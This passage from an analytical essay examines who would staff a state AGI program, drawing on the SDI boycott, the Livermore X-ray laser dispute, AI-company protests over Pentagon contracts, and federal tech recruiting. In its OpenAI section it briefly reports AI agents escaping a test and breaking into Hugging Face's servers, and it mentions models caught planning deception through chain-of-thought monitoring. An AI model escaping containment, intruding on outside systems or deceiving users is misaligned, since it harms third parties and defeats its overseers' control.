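By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, the organizers counted majorities in 59 physics research departments. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986) reported that 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed. Support varied a lot between departments. Physics Today reported that 53 of 73 physicists at Illinois had signed by the end of September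 1985. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported one in three at Harvard, and NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported three in four at Princeton.

Many of these people gave up little by signing. A physicist who studied distant galaxies had little use for SDI money, so he lost nothing by refusing it. James Ionson, who ran SDI's university research program, said that most signers worked in fields that weren't relevant to SDI. He had an obvious interest in playing down the boycott, but the Cornell figures give his claim some support. The director of electrical engineering there estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

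A telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society is a better guide to physicists' opinions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of SDI, paid for the poll, but an outside company carried it out. By 54% to 29%, the physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction, but 77% favored basic laboratory research on it. Many evidently disliked the program but didn't object to all work on it.

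The poll gives a rough idea of how strong sorting could be. If all the physicists who thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction had stayed away, and the others had joined at equal rates, its supporters would have made up 63% of the staff, compared with 29% of the pool, without anyone screening for political views.

Screening might have strengthened the effect. Donald Hicks, a Pentagon official, told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he wasn't particularly interested in giving department money to people who openly rejected its aims, even for basic research. If officials acted on that view, a critic who changed her mind about the boycott might still have had trouble getting a grant.

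### Who did the work instead

SDI had more volunteers than it could fund. Its office said that it received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for university research in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only 10% of them. Even if the boycott had halved the number of proposals from 6,000, the office still had ten for each of the 300 grants. A boycott of that size would, however, have lowered the quality of the funded research. If signers and non-signers were equally good, half of the best 300 proposals would have been missing, and the office would have had to fund the next best instead.

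Many of the people who took SDI money weren't enthusiasts. Some researchers worried about the influence of military money on science but applied anyway, and others saw SDI as the only way to keep their research going, according to the *Christian Science Monitor*'s *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. J. R. Shealy, a Cornell engineer, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. For him, the program wasn't about shooting down missiles, according to Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*. In the terms used for a state AGI program, these researchers had weak outside options, at least for funding.

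The money also went outside the prestigious departments where the pledge had the most support. Universities received $205 million in SDI contracts between 1983 and 1986, and those that came to depend on it included Texas Tech, Auburn and the State University of New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Where the Star Wars Dollars Go* (1987). Congress had appropriated more than $9 billion for SDI by late 1987, and the vast majority went to industrial contractors, so a boycott by professors could embarrass the program but could hardly stop it.

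A state AGI program would depend much more on a few hundred specialists, and no large defense industry could easily replace them. A boycott by most senior staff at frontier laboratories might therefore seriously delay it. But if 500 senior researchers applied and the government had money to hire only 50, a pledge signed by thousands of others would mostly affect which 50 it hired.

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so a pledge to refuse SDI money could have meant promising to resign. Those who objected wrote to Congress instead, asking it to limit the program to exploratory research. By October 1986, more than 2,000 current and former laboratory scientists and engineers had signed the letter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*.

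Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about the program's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. About 90 scientists joined a group that publicly supported SDI.

Recruiting was more personal at Livermore, one of SDI's main research centers. According to the jacket of *Star Warriors* (Broad, 1985), Lowell Wood, a protégé of Teller's, led a group of young weapons scientists and recruited top students from the most competitive American universities. One scientist in the book described his work as a way to save people from weapons of death and called it a moral decision. The same motive might have made him a safety idealist in another program.

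### The X-ray laser

Wood's group worked on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The bomb would explode in space, and thin rods around it would turn part of its energy into X-ray beams just before the blast destroyed the rods. In theory, each beam could hit a different missile. The first design was called Excalibur. A later one, Super-Excalibur, would have been far brighter, but at the end of 1984 it was still mostly theoretical, and nobody had tested the whole concept in a nuclear explosion.

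Roy Woodruff was the associate director responsible for the program. He believed that Teller and Wood were giving officials in Washington "overly optimistic and technically incorrect" accounts of it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later compared their claims with what Woodruff and the laboratory's managers had said. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) gives these examples:

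| Claim | Woodruff's view | What he managed to tell the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Teller to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, December 1983: test results agreed closely with predictions, and the laser was ready for engineering | The agreement was looser, and the laser wasn't ready | He drafted a letter but didn't send it. He sent a memo in January and had a brief meeting in February |
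| Teller to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, December 1984: a laser the size of a desk could potentially shoot down all Soviet land-based missiles in its view | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | He drafted a letter but didn't send it. He briefed Nitze for two hours and left nothing in writing |
| Teller to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, December 1984: with luck, Super-Excalibur might be possible in principle within a few years | Overly optimistic | Nothing |
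| Wood to William Casey, the CIA director, April 1985: tests had reached certain levels of energy and efficiency | They hadn't | Nothing, because he couldn't get a meeting |

Woodruff didn't send the letters to Keyworth and Nitze because Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send them. Batzel said that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller as a "technical optimist" and wouldn't be misled. Batzel objected to the Nitze letter partly because it discussed funding, which was supposed to go through the Department of Energy. He suggested that Woodruff make his case in person.

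A university spokesman later said Batzel's position was that Woodruff could say what he liked as a scientist, but only Batzel could speak for the laboratory. This made Woodruff's senior job a handicap. Teller could write to the White House as a famous individual, but a letter from the associate director in charge of the laser would look like the laboratory's official view. As a result, Nitze had Teller's claims in writing but had to rely on memory for Woodruff's corrections.

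In October 1985 Woodruff gave up his post. He explained in a grievance letter to the University of California, which ran the laboratory, that staying had "lent my personal technical credibility" to Teller's and Wood's statements. The boycotters had given much the same reason for refusing SDI grants. Woodruff moved to a unit that analyzed foreign weapons, and he accused Batzel of downgrading him to an entry-level analyst and denying him any visible work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987).

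The public learned of the dispute two years later, after someone mailed copies of the letter to a scientist whose group largely opposed SDI. Woodruff confirmed that the copies were genuine but called their release "totally inappropriate". He also said that outsiders would never learn which claims he disputed, because those claims were legitimately classified. His resignation in 1985 had no more influence on outsiders than Rotblat's had in 1944. But within days of the publicity, the university promised him a suitable job and GAO opened its investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*.

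### The case for Teller and Wood

GAO reported in June 1988 that the laboratory's official managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. In his January 1984 memo to Keyworth, Woodruff had described two of the three test results that Teller mentioned as being in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Officials had also forecast that Excalibur could reach its intended brightness within about the time Teller gave, if Congress funded it. GAO asked selected Livermore scientists about the disputed claims, and they disagreed about whether the claims were accurate.

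Teller's defenders could also point to the qualifications in his letters, such as "considerable luck" and "in principle". Wood had based his figures for the CIA on test results that the laboratory believed at the time and corrected later that year. Two physicists who reviewed the dispute for the Department of Energy found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their opinions as their own. The officials who heard Teller and Wood told one reviewer, John Foster, that they hadn't been misled.

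These findings are weaker than they look. GAO used the official managers' statements as its standard and didn't try to determine whether either side was right, so it showed mainly that optimism was widespread at Livermore. Senior officials also have an obvious reason to deny being fooled. Foster had helped found the laboratory and had directed it. The other reviewer, George Dacey, thought Batzel was within his rights but admitted that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

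Congressman Pete Stark later led a campaign to make GAO retract its report, calling it inaccurate and biased. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). A Los Angeles Times review (1992) of Broad's later book about Teller was much harsher than GAO had been, and described Teller's stories about the laser as unsupported by fact.

The evidence favors Woodruff on the claim about Soviet missiles. Batzel himself told Congress in 1986 that no data supported the claim, though he later added that none refuted it. The United States never built an X-ray laser weapon, but the program never got the budget its managers had assumed, so its failure doesn't prove that their original forecasts were unreasonable.

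### Did Livermore attract optimists?

Selection on beliefs would explain why even the official forecasts were optimistic, since people who thought an X-ray laser was a fantasy had little reason to spend their careers on one. At a presentation in June 1982, the program's leader gave a date for reaching Excalibur's brightness goal. Eight months later, the estimate had slipped by a few years, which suggests that the first one was too optimistic.

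Money explains the laboratory's confidence at least as well as who worked there. Livermore used promising reports about the laser to win more federal funding, and any laboratory seeking funding has a reason to sound confident, whoever works there. To separate the two explanations, someone would have needed to ask the scientists for private forecasts that couldn't affect their budget and compare them with forecasts from equally well-informed people who had declined to join. Such people would have been hard to find, since much of the evidence was secret.

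Sorting doesn't explain why Woodruff objected. He was a weapons scientist with 19 years at the laboratory, and he wanted the laser to succeed. In a draft he circulated inside Livermore in early 1985, he wrote that it was too early to sell Super-Excalibur as more than a concept, but he also called it "a very good idea" that the laboratory should develop as rapidly as possible. An AGI program staffed entirely by hawks could have the same kind of argument, with one insisting that the safety tests had failed and another telling the president that they had nearly passed.

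Whether the objection reaches anyone would then depend on the program's rules. Woodruff could brief officials because he held a senior post, and GAO could investigate because Congress was entitled to see classified files. A junior engineer would have had neither advantage. Just after the GAO report came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

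### What Gusterson found

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson went to Livermore at the end of the Reagan years to study its nuclear weapons designers. He had been an antinuclear activist, and he became interested partly because he liked a Livermore scientist he had debated, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). He spent two and a half years researching his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

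Gusterson recalled in the magazine Guernica that he found both Democrats and Republicans among the weapons scientists, including some who had protested against the Vietnam War or taken part in the civil rights movement. He had expected conservatives who feared communist domination. Some of the scientists also opposed the Reagan and Bush administrations' policies, according to University of California Press's summary of his book *Nuclear Rites*, so they hadn't all become conservative with age. MIT News reported that three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians, a group one might also expect to have moral doubts about the work.

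One scientist told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral, but he was comfortable with nuclear weapons because he was convinced nobody would ever use them. A recruiter who knew only that he had strong moral objections to killing might have rejected him.

So the belief that nuclear weapons prevent wars probably influenced who joined more than party politics did. The poll of physicists supports this. They opposed SDI by nearly two to one, but they tended to approve of the Trident nuclear submarine, and almost half approved of Reagan's general performance. They objected to one program, and it would have been hard to predict that from how they voted.

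But a belief that nearly everyone at a laboratory shares may have formed after they arrived. Gusterson studied how working at Livermore turned people into weapons scientists. In *Nuclear Rites*, a review of the book, Yee (1998) notes that Gusterson treated getting a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets, as a rite of passage. Once cleared, scientists could discuss their work in detail only with other cleared people. Gusterson also interpreted nuclear tests as rituals. A scientist who had designed a bomb, watched it explode as predicted and found that nobody was hurt could come to feel that people had these weapons under control.

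Gusterson's fieldwork can't show how much of this confidence the scientists brought with them. He met people already working at Livermore, so he mostly missed those who had refused an offer or had left because they lost faith in deterrence. Wood's handpicked group may also have differed from the rest of the laboratory.

If a government hoped to keep its AGI program balanced by hiring people with varied politics, socialization would be a bigger problem than sorting. A liberal researcher might join because she thought the program would stop anyone from using AGI as a weapon. If she could then discuss her secret work only with colleagues, and a dozen models in a row passed their tests without hurting anyone, she might become as confident as they were that the next one would be safe.

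## AI company staff and military work, 2018 to 2026

The physicists who pledged to refuse Strategic Defense Initiative funding were mostly giving up money they could do without. AI researchers have usually faced a harder decision, because their employer took on military work after they had joined. Their protests are some of the best evidence of how the people likely to be recruited to a state AGI program feel about working for the state, though nearly all of the protesters would have done so through a company.

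### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone surveillance footage, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. The next year thousands of employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war." Some staged a walkout and several resigned. Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

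Microsoft employees had less success. In 2018 they asked the company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but Microsoft kept its bid and won in October 2019.

Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. For almost seven years before that, people who took a job at Google could reasonably expect not to work on weapons. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it had also promised that the laboratory's technology would never be used for military purposes. These promises may have attracted an unusually large share of people who object to military work. If so, staff elsewhere in the industry would be less opposed to it than the protests at Google suggest.

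### What AI professionals thought in 2020

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) tested whether the protesters were typical. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, and emailed about 4,000 of them. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, 39% neutral and 24% negative.

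Only 160 people, or 4% of those invited, replied. Leaving national security out of the invitation made no noticeable difference to the response rate, which suggests that the topic itself didn't put people off. But nobody knows what the other 96% thought. The true share of people with negative views would be about 38% if they were half as likely to reply as everyone else, and about 13% if they were twice as likely. The survey also predates both ChatGPT and Anthropic.

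An experiment within the survey produced clearer results. Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts, chosen at random, and asked whether they would work on it. When the project would predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 18 of 21 people were willing. When it would build augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers, 8 of 19 were. These groups are tiny, but the gap is large. (A headset is also fairly mild as military technology goes, and a weapon that picked its own targets might have done worse.)

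Among people who already felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Administrative or other non-combat work had the opposite pattern, attracting 25% of the positive group and 45% of the negative one. A government that tried to recruit hawks by advertising its AGI program as a race against China would therefore appeal mostly to people who were already inclined to join. Civic duty was the only benefit on the list that the two groups didn't choose at significantly different rates, so an appeal to patriots might attract a wider range of people than an appeal to hawks.

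People who felt positive about Pentagon work often named security clearance requirements as a drawback, but among the 17 people in the negative group for this question, only one did (6%). That group is small, but the pattern makes sense because people who object to what the Pentagon might do with their work have little reason to care about the paperwork, which matters more to people who like the work. Vetting might therefore deter supporters of a state program as well as doubters.

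Respondents who knew the Pentagon better, had worked on its projects or trusted the government more also felt more positive. This could be because people who already liked the military took jobs with military contractors (sorting), or because working with officers made the officers seem less alarming (socialization).

More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted American technology companies in general, the US government or the US military. Most respondents worked at American technology companies, so many must have thought their own company unusually trustworthy. This is what we would expect if, as Van den Steen argues, people overrate the projects they choose, though respondents may also have known their own employer better. If the same pattern held in a state program, its staff would trust the government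 with AGI far more than the researchers who stayed away would.

### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI agrees

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent about two months in early 2026 trying to stop Google from signing a military contract without firm limits. He resigned in June. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives only his side and mostly doesn't quote private conversations, so readers can't check his account of them.

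The companies and the Pentagon disagreed over the phrase "all lawful use". Anthropic's existing Pentagon contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, so that its use of the models would be limited only by law. The law allows a good deal. For example, agencies can buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

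In the last week of February, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and issued the supply-chain designation that Anthropic later challenged in court.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that same Friday, after publicly supporting Anthropic's limits. It said its deal also excluded domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Employees protested and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, as Nolan reported.

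Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the agreement. In a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, she accepted that "AI has an important role in national security" but objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before settling what it would rule out. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's approval and killing without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got."

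At Google, Turner and some friends wrote a petition asking Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed the same lines. About 250 people signed within a day or two. The signers admitted in a footnote that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but that they had asked to protect only Americans because this seemed more likely to succeed. Szilard weakened his petition in 1945 for a similar reason. Both petitions show what the signers thought they could get, which may have been less than they wanted.

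Eighteen people from Google DeepMind, including Dean, also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to a New York Times report that Turner quoted, the signatures worried some officials, who remembered Maven and thought Google might back out again. So the staff had some influence, though more on the government than on Google. The brief also made their names public, so an official hiring for a state program could easily check who had signed, just as Donald Hicks might have checked who opposed the missile shield.

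### Google signs

Late in April, around 600 employees signed another letter, this time asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the organizers' claim that hundreds of the signers were AI researchers. Google signed a classified agreement anyway, and the news came out within a day or so.

The agreement allows Google's AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google can't veto lawful uses, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

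On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements made it harder for objectors to avoid military work by changing employers. In 2018 an engineer who disliked Google's contract could find many AI jobs with no link to the Pentagon. By May 2026, Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that had refused the new terms, and even Anthropic was willing to do military work within limits. If objectors moved there, Anthropic would become the laboratory with the most people who care about such limits, and a government that nationalized it would inherit those employees. There's no evidence yet that many have moved.

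Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons why Google ignored them this time. Layoffs had made everyone easier to replace. Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that people used to organize against Maven. Its competitors had signed similar terms, and the way Anthropic was treated showed what might happen to a company that refused. Google also never announced the deal internally, so some staff didn't know about it. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher, fewer than the thousands who signed in 2018.

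The departure of objectors might be another reason. Some of the strongest left after Maven, and others may have left when Google dropped its pledge in 2025. No published figures show whether Google's staff had become more comfortable with military work or just more careful about voicing objections.

Some staff tried to unionize. Fortune (2026) reported that two unions had asked Google to recognize them as representatives of about 1,000 staff tied to DeepMind's London office. Google said the request was at a very early stage and that no vote to unionize had taken place.

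### Counting the departures

Five people are publicly known by name to have resigned over these agreements.

| Who left | Job | When | View of military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Robotics, OpenAI | Soon after OpenAI's agreement | Accepted it in principle |
| Alex Turner | AI safety, Google DeepMind | June | Accepted it within limits |
| René Mayrhofer | Android security director, Google | Gave notice by mid-June | Unclear; he said management had "lost its moral compass" |
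| Andreas Kirsch | Research, Google DeepMind | October | Objected to weak oversight and unreliable models |
| Sofia Liguori | Engineering, Google DeepMind | October | Opposed it |

At least two of the five accepted national security work in principle. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for Google that would have required human control over the use of force and banned AI from searching bulk data for suspects. It allowed missile defense, logistics and the analysis of people already under investigation. He signed the April letter against all classified work even though he disagreed with where it set the limit.

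The day after the deal, Kirsch wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work at DeepMind (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, 2026), but he stayed for about five more months. When he left, he told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "meaningful enough" for safe use in military and classified settings (Mint, *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*). He objected to how the military would use the models, and he might have accepted a deal with better controls.

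Liguori objected to much more. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. Google's contract with the Israeli government had already made her doubt the company. The day after the Pentagon deal, she stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, and by October she no longer believed the technology would do society more good than harm. She is an Italian citizen living in London, so a US program that required citizenship could not have hired her.

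Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter against military contracts in May 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. That implies a staff of about 4,000, so the three public resignations amount to fewer than one in a thousand. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave but gave no total. If 5% of staff left each year for ordinary reasons, that would be 200 people, and a few dozen quiet resignations over the Pentagon could easily go unnoticed among them.

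The share of Google employees who signed the April letter depends on which employees one counts. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* compared the 600 signers with Google's workforce of nearly 195,000, which makes them 0.3%. But most of those employees don't work on AI models. If all 600 had worked at DeepMind, they would have been about 15% of its staff. The share among people who build the models is probably between these figures, and it matters more to a state program than the share among Google's other employees.

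The gap between the number who signed and the number who left is roughly what the 2020 survey would suggest. Respondents who disliked a hypothetical battlefield contract mostly said they would avoid working on it or raise it with a superior, and very few considered resigning.

### Whether a senior person can do more by staying

Turner thought that a hundred engineers quitting wouldn't sway Google, but that a few people it couldn't replace might. His main hope was Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had signed the same pledge.

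He wanted Dean to act alone because he thought a group would be easy to break up. Pichai could offer each member a large retention bonus, and once one accepted, the rest would lose their nerve. If five senior people agreed to threaten resignation together and each had an 80% chance of holding firm, all five would hold firm only about a third of the time. One person with enough influence is more likely to succeed, if such a person exists and is willing.

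Dean never publicly threatened to leave, and Turner guessed from the weak contract that he hadn't done so privately either. Hassabis passed Turner's own proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner wrote that they never gave him an assessment. A Google spokesperson later told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas.

Hassabis defended working with governments by arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values might not win. He has also argued that people who earn trust inside a company can help decide safety questions when they arise. Turner replied that Hassabis had been present for all of these contracts and that the classified deal contained no binding limits.

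That point is fair for this deal, but staying may still achieve something. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg reviewed, though Google officially blamed a lack of resources. Insiders who prevent something usually get no public credit, so the public record makes internal dissent look less effective than it is. A safety idealist in a state program would also find it hard to judge whether her presence was doing any good.

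Turner's safety argument against the deal could persuade some people to join the government. Researchers who read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, can sometimes catch it planning to deceive its users. Google's staff couldn't do this on an isolated military network, and Turner thought the military wouldn't by default have anyone trained to do it. A researcher who shared his worry might conclude that the military needs people like her.

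### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees at private laboratories can evidently speak quite freely. In 2026 they signed open letters, backed a competitor in court and criticized their chief executives under their own names. Kirsch said publicly that he was ashamed of his job, and he kept it for months afterward.

A dispute at OpenAI in October suggests where the limits are. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examine its internal records of the attack. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

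Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said that managers accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the three researchers' public letter, reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

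OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed in full, the company described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter covered, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter that advanced models should remain possible to monitor, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

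Neither side has published the evidence that would settle this. The three may have mishandled information and OpenAI may also have been glad to see them go, or they may have done nothing wrong while their managers honestly believed they had. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on who is right. An engineer who sees three people lose their jobs after working with outside evaluators, and who can't find out which rule they broke, will probably hesitate to reply to METR's next email. The three warned that their former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

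### What a classified program would close

The fired researchers could at least take their case to the public, and OpenAI felt obliged to reply. A classified program would restrict nearly everything that staff did in 2026, roughly as follows:

| What staff did at companies | What would probably happen in a classified program |
|---|---|
| Petitioned executives | Possible, but only among colleagues cleared to know about the issue |
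| Signed open letters and spoke to reporters | A crime if it revealed classified facts, and officials might have to approve even harmless statements |
| Worked with outside evaluators | Only with evaluators who had clearances |
| Explained publicly why they resigned | Only in general terms |
| Asked for a union | The president can exclude national security agencies from collective bargaining |
| Moved to a competitor | Possible, but they couldn't describe much of their recent work |

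Petitions would be harder to organize in a program that gave each team only the information it needed. Turner found signers by posting in a large internal discussion channel and privately contacting people who had reacted with a heart. More than 125 people reacted to one of his messages. In such a program, he might not have learned of the contract, and he would have had no similar channel.

A government program would also find it easier to dismiss staff. OpenAI had to defend its dismissals in public, whereas a government can withdraw someone's clearance, and American courts have generally been unwilling to second-guess such decisions. OpenAI justified the dismissals partly by saying that its work depended on "a high degree of trust". An agency could give the same reason, and secrecy rules might stop someone who lost their clearance from discussing the work that led to it.

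Staff could still complain to an inspector general or to congressional committees with access to classified information. But investigators need to know there is something to look for, and in Woodruff's case they began investigating only after somebody leaked his letter.

### The people who stayed

People who resign publicly are unusual in that they care enough to leave, can afford to, and don't mind publicity. Turner had no job lined up, and he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Most people who disagreed with the deal presumably did less and left no public record of it.

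In a laboratory of 4,000 people with the same opinions as the 2020 sample, about 940 would feel negative about Pentagon work, 1,540 neutral and 1,510 positive. If 250 signed a petition and three resigned in public, newspapers would hear from about a quarter of the critics and none of the people who felt positive. The government could still draw on far more people than it needed, provided that enough of them would also accept the pay, the secrecy and the move. But if it read only the news, it might decide it could never recruit from this laboratory.

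But staff who stay and say nothing may still object to military work. Suppose a researcher dislikes it as much as she would dislike losing $200,000 a year, but would forfeit $500,000 in shares by resigning. She stays and says nothing. Now suppose a state program offers her the same salary and compensates her for the lost shares. She turns it down, because the offer includes no extra money to offset her objection. Counting resignations therefore underestimates how many people would refuse to join a new state laboratory, since they could refuse simply by ignoring an email, whereas leaving a company requires them to act.

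A government that took over an existing laboratory would therefore take on many of these silent objectors. A new laboratory would start with hardly any, and its director could easily mistake the lack of dissent there for agreement among AI researchers in general.

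## Tech Force and War Force: how Washington recruits engineers now

Researchers could easily decline to join a new government laboratory, so it's useful to see who responds when a government recruits technical staff. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched Tech Force, which aims to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years each. In June 2026 the Pentagon added its own branch, War Force.

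Neither Tech Force nor War Force recruits people for frontier research. Tech Force hires software engineers, data specialists and product managers. According to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, the program focuses more on modernizing the government's aging computer systems than on evaluating the most advanced AI models. War Force engineers install and adapt software, including frontier AI, for military units, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* reported. Connecting a company's model to an Army supply database, for example, doesn't require knowing how to train a model.

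### Pay, shares and the way back to industry

The main terms are in the job advertisements and in *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), the Department of Commerce's rules for its own recruits.

| | Tech Force | War Force |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Agencies across the government | Mainly the Pentagon |
| Salary | About $150,000 to $200,000 | $125,776 to $197,200 |
| Length of service | Two years, with extensions up to four | The same |
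| Security clearance | Depends on the agency | Secret or Top Secret |
| Right to a federal job afterward | None | None |

The Tech Force pay range is close to what Anthropic offered an administrative business partner in 2024, and the Anthropic job also came with equity. The pay is much more attractive to a programmer a year or two out of college. The first advertisement on USAJOBS, the government's job site, asked for one year of relevant experience and didn't require a degree.

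Fortune (2025) reported that recruits don't have to sell their shares. Partner companies can also nominate experienced managers, who take unpaid leave to serve. Tech Force expects these managers to keep their unvested shares, but LawAI noted that each company has to check whether it must suspend them. Whether the shares keep vesting could matter more than salary. For example, a manager who earns $300,000 a year in cash and $500,000 in shares would lose $100,000 a year by taking a $200,000 government job if her shares kept vesting, and $600,000 if they didn't.

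A state AGI program would have trouble copying this arrangement. Under the Commerce Department's rules, recruits can't work on matters that "directly and predictably affect their financial interests" or those of their outside employer. An engineer with Nvidia shares could probably rebuild a passport website without breaking that rule. But many decisions in a program that competed with the frontier laboratories could move the price of those laboratories' shares, so staff who held them would need waivers or have to sell.

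More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir, support Tech Force, and nine more joined in June, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. They have promised to consider former recruits for jobs, but FedScoop reported at the launch that they hadn't firmly agreed to hire any. These terms would affect how freely recruits can object, because a junior engineer who hopes to work at one of the partners may need a reference from the official she disagrees with, while a manager on leave can return to her company if her agency ignores her.

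### From 10,000 applications to 500 engineers

Plenty of people applied. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*, put the number at more than 10,000. By June 2, 911 candidates had passed a technical test, a résumé review and interviews and were available to hire, according to figures that OPM's director, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, sent to agencies. That is roughly one in eleven. (The true pass rate could be a bit higher or lower, because the 911 may leave out people already hired or count some people twice, and more people may have applied later.)

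Getting them started in their jobs took longer. In May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work. About 500 were at work by mid-November, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The program is still large by recent standards, since the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year.

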